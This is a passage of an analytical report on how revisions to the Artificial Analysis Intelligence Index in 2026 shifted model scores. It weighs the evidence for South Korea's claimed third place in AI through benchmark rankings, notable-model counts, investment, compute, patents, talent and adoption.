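Artificial Analysis revised the index seven more times by the end of October. Two revisions, 4.3.1 and 4.3.2 in September, changed only the judges and the Elo ratings for AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA, and are not in the table below. In later announcements, the company also gave the share of the total that came from private tests, whose questions or answers the public cannot see.

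| Version | Launch in 2026 | Tests | Agents / coding / science / general | Private share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | 10 | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | – |
| 4.1 | 16 June | 9 | 34 / 24 / 24 / 18 | about 20% |
| 4.1.1 | 6 August | 9 | 34 / 24 / 24 / 18 | about 20% |
| 4.2 | 4 September | 10 | 30 / 20 / 20 / 30 | 40% |
| 4.3 | 7 September | 10 | 30 / 20 / 20 / 30 | 45% |
| 5.0 | 27 October | 9 | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 60% |

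With version 4.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) shifted the index towards agentic tasks. GDPval-AA alone now counted for 20%, and models could take up to 250 steps on each GDPval-AA task instead of 100. The company also replaced the telephone support cases with banking ones, adopted a newer version of Terminal-Bench and removed IFBench, which no longer separated the best models. With the same category scores, the June weights would reverse the order of the invented models above, raising Model A from 45 to 46.2 and lowering Model B from 45.5 to 44.3.

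Artificial Analysis (2026) repaired the index in version 4.1.1 by changing the language models that graded three of the tests and updating the banking test. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, and the leaders kept their places. This version was in force when the science ministry ran its second evaluation, in which the index counted for 25 of 100 points, according to Seo Hyo-bin's *Upset in the Dokpamo Project's Global AI Benchmark Evaluation* (2026).

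Artificial Analysis had planned to save larger changes for version 5, and it had held updates back to keep the index stable while developers launched important models. In September it decided that models were improving too fast to keep waiting. In version 4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, a test in which models answer professional questions about long documents, and removed GPQA Diamond because the best models had mastered it. Version 4.3 followed three days later, according to the changelog in Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*. It used a harder version of Terminal-Bench and replaced the banking cases with office tasks that run across several business programs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had scored 63 in August, scored 51 under version 4.3.

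The index includes private tests because developers can prepare for public ones. Public questions may end up in a model's training data by accident, or a developer may practise on similar questions until the score overstates what the model can do elsewhere. Artificial Analysis doubled the private share in September to make such gaming harder, and by October private tests made up most of the index. Outsiders can therefore no longer inspect many of the questions behind the score, and have to trust that the company and its partners have set sound ones. In January's ranking, inflated scores were the greater risk, because many of the tests in version 4.0 were public.

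Version 5.0 went back to four equal categories, but their contents had changed greatly since January. Artificial Analysis (2026) added a test of research work in five scientific fields and a coding test in which a model must change a real program well enough for its maintainers to accept the change. It also dropped GDPval-AA, which had been the most important addition in January and the most heavily weighted test in June. Tests in which the model works with tools make up 70% of version 5.0, and the other 30% resembles a written exam. Version 5.0.1 corrected the grading of the physics test in November.

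These revisions did not lower every score by the same amount:

| Model | Developer | Older version | Newer version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperCLOVA X SEED Think | Naver | 44 (3.0) | 24 (4.0) | −20 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 73 (3.0) | 51 (4.0) | −22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 61 (4.0) | 56 (4.1) | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Google | 57 (4.0) | 46 (4.1) | −11 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 54 (4.0) | 43 (4.1) | −11 |
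| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 63 (4.1.1) | 51 (4.3) | −12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 53 (4.3) | 57 (5.0) | +4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 55 (4.3) | 46 (5.0) | −9 |

In June the gap between Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model, grew from 7 points to 13, although neither model had changed. The version 4.0 scores for these two models and Gemini come from a copy of the rankings dated 31 May, in lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI Model Ranking* (2026).

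Version 5.0 of the index, which Artificial Analysis launched on 27 October, reversed the order of GPT-6 Astra and Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. GPT-6 Astra led by 57 to 46 under the new version, but on 29 October Song Tae-seop (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro Costs 2.8 Times Less per Task Than Opus 5.5*, told Korean readers that Kimi had beaten it by 55 to 53. With the change of version, the gap between the best model of any kind and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. Most of the Korean contest models are open-weight, so such a change directly affects how close South Korea appears to be to the frontier.

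Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5.0 for people who want to track ability over time on one continuous scale. The research group Epoch AI already had a measure with the same purpose, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many tests into a single scale for comparing models released at different times. The Intelligence Index is for people choosing a model today. A test that every good model passes doesn't help them choose, even though keeping it would make comparisons over time easier.

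### Limits of the score

VentureBeat quoted Artificial Analysis's description of version 4.0 as "a text-only, English language evaluation suite". South Korea's science ministry had given high marks to teams that planned to go beyond text, but such work did not count toward scores on the January index. By version 5.0, some tests included images. In HLE-Diamond, the successor to Humanity's Last Exam, 272 of the 1,000 questions have images. A model that cannot process images receives only the text of those questions, which makes up to 2.7 index points harder for it to earn.

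The Intelligence Index doesn't test Korean. Artificial Analysis covers it in a separate Multilingual Index, in which models answer about 400 multiple-choice questions in each of 16 languages. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. This is a limited test of a language, and it leaves out most of what a Korean office or school would want from a Korean model.

A fuller Korean test probably wouldn't have helped the Korean developers. In October, Seo Hyo-bin's *GPT and Claude Win on Points in Seoul National University's Korean-Language Test* (2026) reported that researchers at the university had put 9,396 questions in Korean to domestic and foreign models. A foreign model scored highest in each of the seven areas, leading the best Korean model by 3.7 percentage points in basic science and 23.6 in common sense and understanding of context. The Korean entrants were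 mostly older models, such as EXAONE 4.0 and SK Telecom's A.X 4.0, while the foreign ones included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the study doesn't establish how the contest models would have done. But it is evidence against the idea that English tests were hiding a Korean lead.

The business newspaper Edaily added that a single number can hardly reflect a model's cost, speed and stability in service, or its usefulness in a particular industry. The score also depends on how much reasoning the model is set to do. Under version 5.0, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, where each task costs about ten times as much. Headlines nearly always give the score at the highest setting, which many customers would not pay for.

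For version 4.0, Artificial Analysis estimated a 95% confidence interval of less than ±1%, based on running certain models more than ten times. That interval covers random variation between runs but not the choice of tests, weights or judges, which matters more. In August, new graders and an update to one test raised the score of Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 by 2.7 points. The small size of some tests also adds error. If the 40 physics problems in version 5.0 were a random sample of all such problems, a model able to solve half of all such problems would typically score about 8 percentage points above or below its true level, which would move the index by 0.8 points. A lead of one or two points is therefore weak evidence that a model is better, though chance would be unlikely to explain a lead of ten.

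Rankings may be more reliable than the gaps between scores. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a separate quality scale from 4,605 test results to study AI prices, then removed the tests whose questions models might have seen in training. The order of the models barely changed, with an agreement of 0.998 out of 1, but the gaps between them changed enough to alter Zhu's estimate of the rate of price decline by two-thirds. This gives some support to a claim about who is third, but less to a claim about how far behind third place is. However, Zhu used a large pool of tests, whereas the Intelligence Index has only nine or ten, and the reversal between Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra shows that replacing several at once can change the order too.

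All of these calculations produce scores for models, and the company's published method includes no way to turn them into a score for a country. A country ranking could compare each country's best model, average its best few, or count its developers above some threshold, and each rule could put a different country third. When Artificial Analysis repeated its ranking in August, Money Today explained South Korea's position by the number of competitive developers rather than the score of any one model. The index doesn't include that criterion, which reflects the company's judgement about what makes a country strong in AI.

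## The January 2026 ranking and whether its evidence supports it

Artificial Analysis published its post around 22 January 2026, about a week after the first cut in the state contest. The post claimed third place for South Korea and listed the scores of five Korean models. All five scores come from version 4.0 of the index, so readers can compare them with each other and with the highest score at the time, which was 51 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

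| Developer | Model | Total parameters | Weights | Score | Share of GPT-5.2's score | Place in the contest that week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE | 236 billion | open | 32 | 63% | first |
| Naver | HyperCLOVA X SEED Think | 32 billion | open | 24 | 47% | just eliminated |
| Motif Technologies | Motif-2-12.7B | 12.7 billion | open | 24 | 47% | turned down in August 2025 |
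| KT | Mi:dm K 2.5 Pro | – | closed | 23 | 45% | turned down in August 2025 |
| Upstage | Solar Open | 102 billion | open | 21 | 41% | still competing |

Artificial Analysis made much the same case in its year-end report, *State of AI*, which it finished after the contest's first cut but before the ministry added Motif. The report credits the contest with "producing multiple near-frontier AI labs". That description loosely fits LG but hardly fits the other labs, since LG's K-EXAONE was the only one of the five models to reach even half of GPT-5.2's score.

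The argument for third place is that several Korean developers have models that score above 20, and that no country apart from the United States and China has either a better top model or as many developers at that level. If both claims are true, South Korea is third. Whether it is *clearly* third depends on the size of its lead, which has to be measured separately for the best model and for the number of developers.

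### Five models above 20

The five Korean developers' models all score above 20, but the count depends heavily on the threshold. Four score above 22 and only one above 25. Solar Open, the lowest of the five, is one point above 20.

The order of the four lower models means little, because only three points separate them. Star News Korea (2026) reported on 5 January that KT said its Mi:dm K model ranked first among small and medium-sized Korean models on the index. Later that month, Mi:dm K 2.5 Pro scored one point below the models from Naver and Motif, and Motif's model is very small.

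LG's lead was also newer than Artificial Analysis suggested. In its year-end report, Artificial Analysis called LG the "clear front-runner" of the past year, "consistently leading in intelligence benchmarks". But on 30 December, The Asia Business Daily reported scores from version 3.0 of the index of 45 for Motif's model, 44 for Naver's, 43 for EXAONE 4.0 (then LG's entry) and 38 for Upstage's Solar Pro 2. LG's eight-point lead in January came entirely from K-EXAONE.

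The list omits two of the five original contest teams, SK Telecom and NC AI. SK Telecom was still competing and had the largest Korean model, A.X K1. The year-end report lists NC AI's latest model as an image model with 1.7 billion parameters, although the company had entered a language model of about 100 billion in the contest. A score for A.X K1 could have strengthened the case for South Korea, so the list may understate the number of Korean developers above 20.

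Artificial Analysis could fairly count Naver's model as a Korean result, even though the science ministry had eliminated it a week earlier for using a Chinese company's image encoder. Naver had trained the language model itself, and version 4.0 of the index tested only text, so the encoder did not contribute to the model's 24 points. The ranking is weaker as evidence of sovereign AI, because one of the five models had just failed the government's own test of independence.

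### The best model

K-EXAONE was 19 points behind GPT-5.2 and ranked seventh among open-weight models. GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Z.ai, ranked first, according to a news item on the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. The Korea Times reported that the open-weight top ten included six Chinese and three American models. Only three of the ten ranked below K-EXAONE, so at least three Chinese models must have ranked above it.

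South Korea's most likely rivals for third place were France, home of the start-up Mistral; Canada, home of Cohere, which sells models to businesses; and the United Arab Emirates. None of these countries had an open-weight model in the same ranking's top ten, so none of their open-weight models can have scored above K-EXAONE's 32.

This does not settle the matter, because the ranking leaves out closed models, and Mistral keeps some of its models closed. On 30 May, Upstage's chief executive, Sung Kim, announced that an unfinished Upstage model had passed 40 on the index and said that only the United States and China had done so before, according to AI Scroll's *South Korea Breaks Into US-China AI Top Tier*. AI Scroll is a minor outlet and Kim was promoting his own model, but if he was right, no French, Canadian or Emirati model had passed 40 by January. One of those countries could still have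 had a closed model that scored between 32 and 40.

A Microsoft study makes a higher French score less likely. In autumn 2025 Microsoft used data from Artificial Analysis to compare countries by their best model, and South Korea came third, according to The Asia Business Daily's *MS*. Microsoft combined seven tests of coding, knowledge and other skills, then calculated how many months each country's best model was behind the frontier. China's DeepSeek V3.1, for example, came out in September 2025 and performed about as well as OpenAI's o3, which had come out in April, so Microsoft put China 5.3 months behind.

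South Korea's model, EXAONE 4.0, was less than six months behind, slightly further than DeepSeek's. KM Journal gives 7 months for France, with a Mistral model, and 7.7 for the United Kingdom. South Korea was therefore at most 0.7 months behind China and between 1 and 1.7 months ahead of France. That supports third place, but a lead of a month or so is weak evidence that South Korea was the clear third.

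Microsoft's study is also only partly independent of the January ranking, because both rely on tests that Artificial Analysis ran. Assigning models to countries can also take a lot of judgement. The study's British entry was Gemma 3, a model from Google, an American company that does much of its AI research in London. If Gemma 3 were counted as American, a different model would have to represent the United Kingdom, which would probably fall further behind. The nationality of the five Korean models is clear, because Korean companies made all of them.

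South Korea's best score in January came from a single company, LG. Without LG, the country's top score would have been 24, and the open-weight top ten would no longer support the #3 claim, because LG's K-EXAONE was the only Korean model in it.

### The number of developers

The case for a *clear* third place is stronger when one counts developers. A chart in Artificial Analysis' year-end report groups the main developers under the United States, China, South Korea and "Other". South Korea has four: KT, LG, Naver and Upstage. The "Other" group includes one each from France (Mistral), Canada (Cohere), Israel (AI21 Labs) and the United Arab Emirates (MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi).

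The company marks the chart as non-exhaustive, and the chart also omits some Korean developers, including Motif and SK Telecom. It records only what kinds of model each developer has, not how good they are. Even so, a country with one developer on the chart would need several more, all scoring above 20, to match South Korea's five, so adding a few omitted developers would probably not be enough.

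The number of developers may not be the right thing to count. Having several makes a country less dependent on one company and gives more engineers experience training a large model. But a company choosing a model wants a good one, and having four that score 21 to 24 does not make up for lacking one that scores 40. The developers may also duplicate each other's work, which wastes computing time in a country short of processors.

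However, the ministry designed the contest to end with two teams, so that public money and processors would go to the strongest developers. Artificial Analysis praised South Korea for having many developers and credited a programme that was meant to stop supporting most of them. The country could still have many developers if the eliminated companies carry on with their own money, as KT and Motif did after August 2025. If they give up, the contest could improve the best Korean model while weakening the main argument for a clear third place.

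*Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (Axios, July 2026) covered developers outside the best-known American and Chinese companies. It presented Mistral as Europe's best answer to those companies and Cohere as a direct competitor for business customers, and it grouped South Korea with the United Arab Emirates as countries with "top-tier models". Axios wasn't ranking countries, so this is weak evidence against South Korea's position, but it suggests that the country's lead over the others was not obvious to people who followed the industry without using the index.

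### South Korea's position before the contest

In its year-end report, Artificial Analysis says the contest "has catalyzed" AI development in South Korea. The timing makes this somewhat plausible at first, since the money, processors and deadlines came in the second half of 2025 and the new models followed in December and January. But two Korean models had already done well on the index in July 2025, before the ministry chose any teams.

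Upstage announced on 21 July that Solar Pro 2 had scored 58 and ranked twelfth. The Asia Business Daily reported that the model had beaten OpenAI's GPT-4.1, at 53, and a small Mistral model, at 55. Elon Musk, whose company xAI had the top model, shared the result and added that Grok was "still number one".

LG did better nine days later, when EXAONE 4.0 ranked eleventh overall and fourth among open-weight models, according to The Asia Business Daily's *LG AI Model 'Exaone 4.0' Ranks 11th Globally, 4th Among Open Models*. People had downloaded it more than 500,000 times in two weeks. Taewon Kim (2025), of the state's National Information Society Agency, later presented a chart of the index from that summer, in which Grok 4 led with 73 and EXAONE 4.0 had 64. The ten models above EXAONE 4.0 were all American or Chinese.

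Judged by its best model, South Korea was therefore already third on 30 July, five days before the ministry announced the winning teams. Companies had been able to apply since 20 June, and the prospect of support may have encouraged them, but no company would train a model like EXAONE 4.0 in five weeks just because applications had opened. The Microsoft study used the same model and also put South Korea third. The contest can't have created South Korea's position, because the country was third before the contest had funded anything.

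Over the next five months, the best Korean model fell from fourth among open-weight models (EXAONE 4.0) to seventh (K-EXAONE), even though K-EXAONE was much larger. LG's models had improved, but those of several American and Chinese developers had improved more. The best Korean score also fell from 88% to 63% of the top score, but the ranks are better evidence because part of that fall comes from the harder tests in version 4.0 of the index.

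### What the contest may have added

K-EXAONE is the best evidence in the contest's favour. LG AI Research's *Korea's Flagship AI, Completed with Proprietary Technology* explains that South Korea had concentrated on relatively small models because it lacked processors, and that the state project was supplying processors, data and skilled people. EXAONE 4.0 had 32 billion parameters and K-EXAONE has 236 billion, more than seven times as many. LG has reason to praise a project that supports it, but an increase this large within months of getting access to hundreds of advanced processors is what one would expect if processors had been the bottleneck.

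There were other causes too. LG told The Korea Times that K-EXAONE drew on five years of the company's own research, and pointed to a change in the model's attention mechanism, which determines which earlier words the model uses when it processes a new one. Global attention compares each word with the whole text, which takes a lot of computation when the text is long. Sliding-window attention compares it only with nearby words. K-EXAONE combines the two, and LG said this cut memory use and computation by 70% compared with EXAONE 4.0. Without such savings, the same processors would have supported a smaller model or a shorter training run.

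The scores from December and January allow a rough comparison between companies that received state processors and companies that did not. They come from different versions of the index, but two models appear in both sets. Naver's went from 44 to 24 and Motif's from 45 to 24, so each January score was a little over half the December one. At the same ratio, LG's older model, EXAONE 4.0, would have scored about 23 in January, and Upstage's, Solar Pro 2, about 21.

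| Developer | Older model, December (version 3.0) | Older model, estimate for version 4.0 | New model, January (version 4.0) | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research | 43 | about 23 | 32 | about 9 |
| Upstage | 38 | about 21 | 21 | about 0 |

LG and Upstage were entitled to the same number of processors from the state, yet LG gained about nine points and Upstage none. These are rough estimates, because a change of tests doesn't affect every model equally. Upstage had also set out to train a larger model from scratch in about four months, which may benefit only later versions. But the comparison suggests that the state's processors helped a company that was already strong and were not enough on their own to produce a better model.

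Upstage's plans also show how hard it is to separate the contest's effect from what companies would have done anyway. When Upstage announced the Solar Pro 2 result on 21 July, it said its next model would have 100 billion parameters, and Solar Open has 102 billion. The announcement came two weeks before the ministry chose Upstage, which suggests that the company would have tried to build such a model regardless. But applications closed the same day, so Upstage may have planned the model with the contest in mind. Without the state's processors, it might have built the model later or made it smaller.

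The contest explains K-EXAONE better than it explains the number of Korean developers on the list. Of the five, only LG and Upstage could use the state's processors. Naver took part until January but rented processors to the project instead of receiving them. KT and Motif had applied unsuccessfully, yet both scored higher than Upstage, Motif with a model about one-eighth the size of Upstage's Solar Open. A Korean company could therefore reach the low twenties on the index, where four of the five developers scored, without the contest's processors.

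This is a problem for the company's argument. The number of developers is the better reason for calling South Korea a clear third, but most of those developers got little or no help from the state's processors. The state's contribution is easiest to see in K-EXAONE, but a single strong model is a weaker reason for calling the country's third place clear.

A defender of the claim could answer that a contest also affects the companies that lose. KT and Motif had a public defeat to make up for, and both had strong results within five months. Motif applied again as soon as the ministry reopened the contest. Deadlines mattered too. Naver released its model on 29 December, the day before the teams presented their work in Seoul. The word "catalyzed" is broad enough to include all of these effects.

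But the companies might have behaved the same way without a contest. Upstage and LG were already competing for the top Korean place on the index in July, and KT sells AI to business customers, which gives it its own reason to have a good model. Separating the two explanations would require a comparison with a country that has similar companies but no contest, and nobody has offered one. According to Edaily, when Artificial Analysis repeated the ranking in August, it named domestic talent and public investment alongside the contest's competitive incentives. This broader explanation fits the evidence better than the contest alone, because the talent was there before July 2025.

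### Ha Jung-woo and the Korean response

Ha Jung-woo, then the president's senior secretary for AI, shared the company's assessment in January. The assessment matched the aim he had described in a December interview. According to the Asia Business Daily, the government reasoned at the time that, with third place secure, South Korea could compete with China on security and trust.

In the same interview, Asia Business Daily reported, Ha rejected the idea that AI was a bubble about to burst, but said the government "must always be prepared with a Plan B". His plan was to connect AI with factories, robots and energy, and to invest jointly with countries such as the United Arab Emirates. So he had committed the government to using AI in the wider economy before any ranking appeared, and a high place for Korean language models was only part of his aim.

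Ha soon resigned to run for office for the Democratic Party, and on 28 April he announced a campaign promise that "Korea can also achieve a top-three position in AI". The Asia Business Daily's *AI Leaders Step Down in Less Than a Year*, a reporter's column, pointed out that President Lee had made nearly the same pledge less than a year earlier, and questioned the sincerity of officials who left so quickly. The promise is also hard to reconcile with the January assessment, which already placed Korea third, unless Ha, like the government's action plan, meant more by the phrase than language model scores.

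LG was more restrained about its own result. Lee Jin-sik, its lead developer, called K-EXAONE "a starting point toward a frontier-grade model", conceding that it was not one yet.

By June, part of the Korean trade press no longer thought it was enough for Korea to have its own models. In *The US Races on Performance, China on Monetisation* (2026), Jang Yu-mi wrote that the Korean AI industry had failed to make an impact in global competition, despite its reputation for having independent models. According to Jang, companies now competed on performance, cost and earning money from business customers. The January ranking measured only performance, on which the best Korean model was 19 points behind.

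## Other measures of national standing, spring and summer 2026

Three months after Artificial Analysis made its claim, Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) also ranked South Korea third, but by the number of "notable" AI models released in 2025. The ranking appeared in HAI's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics unrelated to the Intelligence Index. The Korea Times' *Korea ranks 3rd globally in key AI models* (2026) reports that the science ministry highlighted this result and South Korea's first place in AI patents per person. The same AI Index ranked the country 12th for private investment and 18th for the share of people who use AI.

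### What makes a model "notable"

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* takes its list of notable models from Epoch AI, whose staff choose them by hand. A model can qualify by advancing the state of the art, being historically significant or attracting many citations. It counts for a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution there, so a model with authors in two countries counts for both. Stanford HAI warns that the list is not a census. The country totals also don't measure quality, since a model that barely qualifies counts as much as the best model of the year.

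The original edition, published on 13 April, used the list as it stood on 12 February. A revised edition used the list of 22 April.

| Place | Notable models of 2025, original edition | Revised edition |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 59 |
| China | 30 | 35 |
| South Korea | 5 | 8 |
| Canada | 1 | 1 |
| France | 1 | 1 |
| Hong Kong | 1 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 1 |
| Singapore | – | 1 |

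South Korea had risen quickly. The 2024 edition listed no Korean model, which The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Listed Among 'Notable AI Models'... Regains Pride but Faces Investment Decline* (2025) called humiliating. The 2025 edition listed one, LG's EXAONE 3.5, which was enough for fourth place according to DigitalToday (2026). Countries below the United States and China have so few listed models that one or two can move a country several places.

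LG made four of the five models in the original count, according to Stanford HAI's chart, although Kwon Bo-kyung (2026), of the steelmaker POSCO's research institute, credits them to five different companies in *The Standing of Korea's AI Industry and the Tasks Ahead*. Without LG, South Korea would have had one notable model, the same number as Canada, France and the United Kingdom each had. The January ranking had the same weakness of relying on one company, because LG's K-EXAONE was the only Korean model in the open-weight top ten.

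### From five models to eight

The science ministry thought five was too few and asked Stanford HAI to check the Korean models released in 2025. On 23 April the ministry announced that the count would rise to eight. According to DigitalToday, the ministry said the count changed because the original edition had omitted some models.

The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (2026) listed all eight models. Four are LG's (K-EXAONE, EXAONE 4.0, EXAONE Deep and EXAONE Path 2.0). The others are Upstage's Solar Open, SK Telecom's A.X K1, NC AI's VAETKI and Naver's 32-billion-parameter HyperCLOVA X model. LG had four models in both editions, so the three additions were almost certainly three of the four non-LG models.

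Stanford HAI explains the change more generally, saying that Epoch AI keeps adding new and older models to its database and that the revised edition uses a later copy. The revision also raised the American count by nine and the Chinese count by five, and corrected an unrelated estimate of how much water AI uses. But the new copy of the database dates from the day before the ministry's announcement, so the Korean request may well have prompted the recount.

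The revised totals also suggest that some of the increase came from Epoch AI assigning countries to models that were already on the list. The places in the table gained 18 models between them, while the whole list grew by only seven, from 95 to 102.

The ministry had a fair case. All five contest teams had shown their models in public on 30 December, so a list of notable Korean models that left out most of them was incomplete. The list may have been out of date, since Epoch AI had only six weeks to add the models before Stanford HAI took its first copy. Database maintainers should correct omissions when someone points them out.

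But the episode shows that the count depends partly on who checks it, since a government that looks for missing models will tend to get a fuller count. The French and British totals stayed at one, and it is unclear whether they would have risen if either government had submitted its own list.

The ministry overstated the case when it told The Asia Business Daily that the world was now recognising the performance of Korean models. The models now counted as notable include NC AI's, which had finished last in the state contest and fallen below its benchmark threshold, and Naver's, which had failed the independence test.

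None of this changes South Korea's third place, because it had five models before the correction and no rival for third place had more than one. Epoch AI would have had to miss four French models for France to match even the original Korean count. The size of the lead is much less certain and depends on the contest, which produced five of the eight models. Stanford HAI's count is therefore good evidence that South Korea develops more large models than any country except the United States and China. Like the January ranking's count of developers, it is weak evidence of how good those models are.

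The government kept using Epoch AI's list as a measure of success. On 11 August the ministry announced that the list included the models all four remaining contest teams had built in the first half of 2026, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *Four Elite Teams' Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026). The correction got less notice abroad, where EconoTimes' *South Korea Targets Top-Three AI Status as Model Output Trails Rivals* (2026) still gave the April figures of 50, 30 and 5 on 19 November.

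### Private investment

Investors put $1.78 billion into Korean AI companies in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, which ranked the country 12th. The United States led with $285.9 billion, followed by China with $12.4 billion and the United Kingdom with $5.9 billion. France and Canada each attracted more than twice as much as South Korea, while Japan attracted $1.1 billion.

These figures cover venture capital and similar financing for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. This favors France and Canada, whose best-known developers, Mistral and Cohere, are start-ups that depend on investors' money. The figures exclude research spending that LG, SK Telecom and Naver can fund from their other businesses. They also exclude government money, a limitation Stanford HAI notes for China, citing an estimate that state funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and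 2023. The same limitation applies to the Korean contest.

So 12th place probably understates what South Korea spends on AI, but it is a fairer measure of the country's start-ups. In 2025, 59 South Korean AI companies received funding for the first time. That put the country ninth, behind countries including the United Kingdom (172), France (84) and Canada (79). A country can have several good language models from large companies and still be a place where new AI companies struggle to raise money.

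### Computing power

Stanford HAI ranks countries by their number of data centres, not by installed AI computing power. South Korea is not among the 15 countries on its chart, which ends with Poland at 144. The count is a poor measure of computing power because a small server building counts the same as a giant AI site. China comes fourth, behind Germany and the United Kingdom, although Germany almost certainly does not have more AI computing power than China.

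Processor counts give a better sense of scale. Stanford HAI estimates that the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 had the combined power of 17.1 million Nvidia H100s. The contest lent three of its teams the equivalent of about 3,000 H100s in total, or 0.02% of that. According to Kwon, the government is also buying a first batch of 10,000 advanced processors for 1.63 trillion won. If each of these equaled two H100s, the rate the contest used for Nvidia's newer B200, the batch would be about 0.1% of the world total.

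These sums leave out the processors that Korean companies own, so they can't be used to rank the country, but they show how few processors the state had to offer developers. Nvidia has announced that it will supply South Korea with more than 260,000 processors, which at the same rate would equal about 3% of the 2025 total. That would be a large increase, but only once the processors are running.

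### Patents

South Korea's best result in the AI Index is for patents. It had 14.31 granted AI patents per 100,000 inhabitants in 2024, according to Stanford HAI, ahead of Luxembourg (12.25), China (6.95), the United States (4.68) and Japan (4.30). France and the United Kingdom each had about 0.6.

Counting patents per person can favour small countries, as Luxembourg's second place shows, but South Korea also ranks third in the world by total patents. Its rate per person implies roughly 7,300 patents for a population of about 51 million. China received about 98,000 and the United States about 15,900. All of Europe received 3,900, India about 500 and the rest of the world, including South Korea and Japan, 13,660. Subtracting South Korea's share from that last group leaves at most about 6,400 for any other country in it.

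Many of these patents have had little influence. Patents usually cite the earlier patents they build on, so citations are a rough guide to an invention's importance. Ten years after publication, about 42% of Korean AI patents have no citations, compared with 32% of Japanese and 19% of American ones. Japan also has a larger share of all citations to AI patents, 6.9% to South Korea's 4.8%. Patents get most of their citations from their own country, which helps the United States more than Japan, so Japan's advantage over South Korea is probably real.

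South Korea is not among the ten places on Stanford HAI's chart of those with the most papers in the 100 most cited AI papers of 2024. The chart includes the United Kingdom, with nine papers, and Canada, with five.

### Researchers gained and lost

Stanford HAI uses a database from the company Zeki to count leading AI authors and inventors outside China. It counts 5,960 in South Korea, which ranks 16th of 21. The United Kingdom has 34,370, Canada 31,450, France 18,820, Japan 6,280 and the United Arab Emirates 3,090.

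The Korean figure is suspiciously low, since the country received more AI patents than that in a single year. Zeki may set a high bar for inclusion, or it may miss people who work mainly in Korean. Kwon's broader estimates for 2024 are 57,000 AI specialists in South Korea, 70,000 in France, 110,000 in the United Kingdom and 780,000 in the United States. South Korea is behind its European rivals in both sets of figures, but France's lead is more than three to one in Zeki's and only about five to four in Kwon's.

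Both sources that Stanford HAI uses for migration show slightly more AI specialists leaving South Korea than arriving. Zeki's data for 2025 show an average net loss of 1.75 people for South Korea and 7.08 for Canada, and net gains of 5.17 for the United Kingdom and 2.58 for the United Arab Emirates. France and Japan were level. LinkedIn data show a Korean net loss of about 0.35 for every 10,000 members. Only the direction of the LinkedIn figures deserves much weight, because Stanford HAI's two charts of them are inconsistent. One shows a net gain of 1.23 for Canada and the other a gain of 0.07.

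Low pay is a likely reason that AI specialists leave South Korea. Kwon reports that AI skills raise a worker's pay by 6% in South Korea, compared with 25% in the United States, 18% in Canada and 15% in the United Kingdom and France. A new PhD in AI earns about 41 million won (about $30,000) a year in South Korea and $114,000 in the United States. Many Korean employers tie pay to length of service, which makes it hard to offer young specialists the market rate. About 11,000 Korean AI specialists, or 16% of the total, live abroad, compared with an average of about 10% in other fields.

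This is a more serious problem for the country's model builders than the small yearly flows suggest, because training a large model requires a few people who have done it before. The contest was meant to produce such people. If the best of them leave for jobs abroad that pay nearly four times as much, South Korea will have spent public money training engineers for another country.

### Memory chips

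South Korea is ahead of even the United States and China in memory chips. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep them from sitting idle. Stanford HAI names SK Hynix and Samsung, both Korean, and Micron, an American company, as the three leading manufacturers, so none of South Korea's rivals for third place in AI has one.

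South Korea is much weaker in making the processors themselves. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, including Nvidia's. Kwon reports that Samsung has 7.2% of the market for making chips to other companies' designs, compared with TSMC's 69.9%.

A strong memory industry does not directly improve a country's language models, since SK Hynix and Samsung sell to whoever builds the processors. But it brings in money and gives South Korea a product that every AI developer needs. It also affects where Korean talent goes. About 20% of the Korean specialists in Zeki's database work on hardware and connected devices, the highest share of any country in the database.

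### Use by people and companies

In the second half of 2025, 30.7% of South Korea's population used AI, according to Microsoft estimates that Stanford HAI reproduces. The country had risen from 25th place to 18th in six months, and its gain of 4.8 percentage points was the largest among the top 30. The United Arab Emirates came first with 64%. France had 44%, the United Kingdom 38.9% and Canada 35%. Japan was outside the top 30.

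The United States was 24th, at 28.3%, so a country can evidently build the world's best models without having the highest rate of use. South Korea's 18th place is therefore not evidence against its standing as a developer. It matters more for the government's wider aim of making the whole economy one of the top three in AI.

Comparable figures for companies are harder to find. Stanford HAI relies on a McKinsey survey whose results are grouped by region. In Asia-Pacific, excluding Greater China, 82% of the organisations surveyed used AI in at least one part of their business. This was the lowest share of any region, but only six percentage points below the world average. Kwon cites an OECD finding that only 42% of Korean companies using AI train their staff in it.

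South Korea compares better on factory automation, with 1,220 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, more than any other country. Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (2026) gives 449 for Germany and 446 for Japan. But as EconoTimes points out, the figure doesn't show how many of the robots use AI. Many may be doing what factory robots did 20 years ago. The figure is better evidence that Korean manufacturers are willing to automate than that they have adopted AI.

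### Composite rankings

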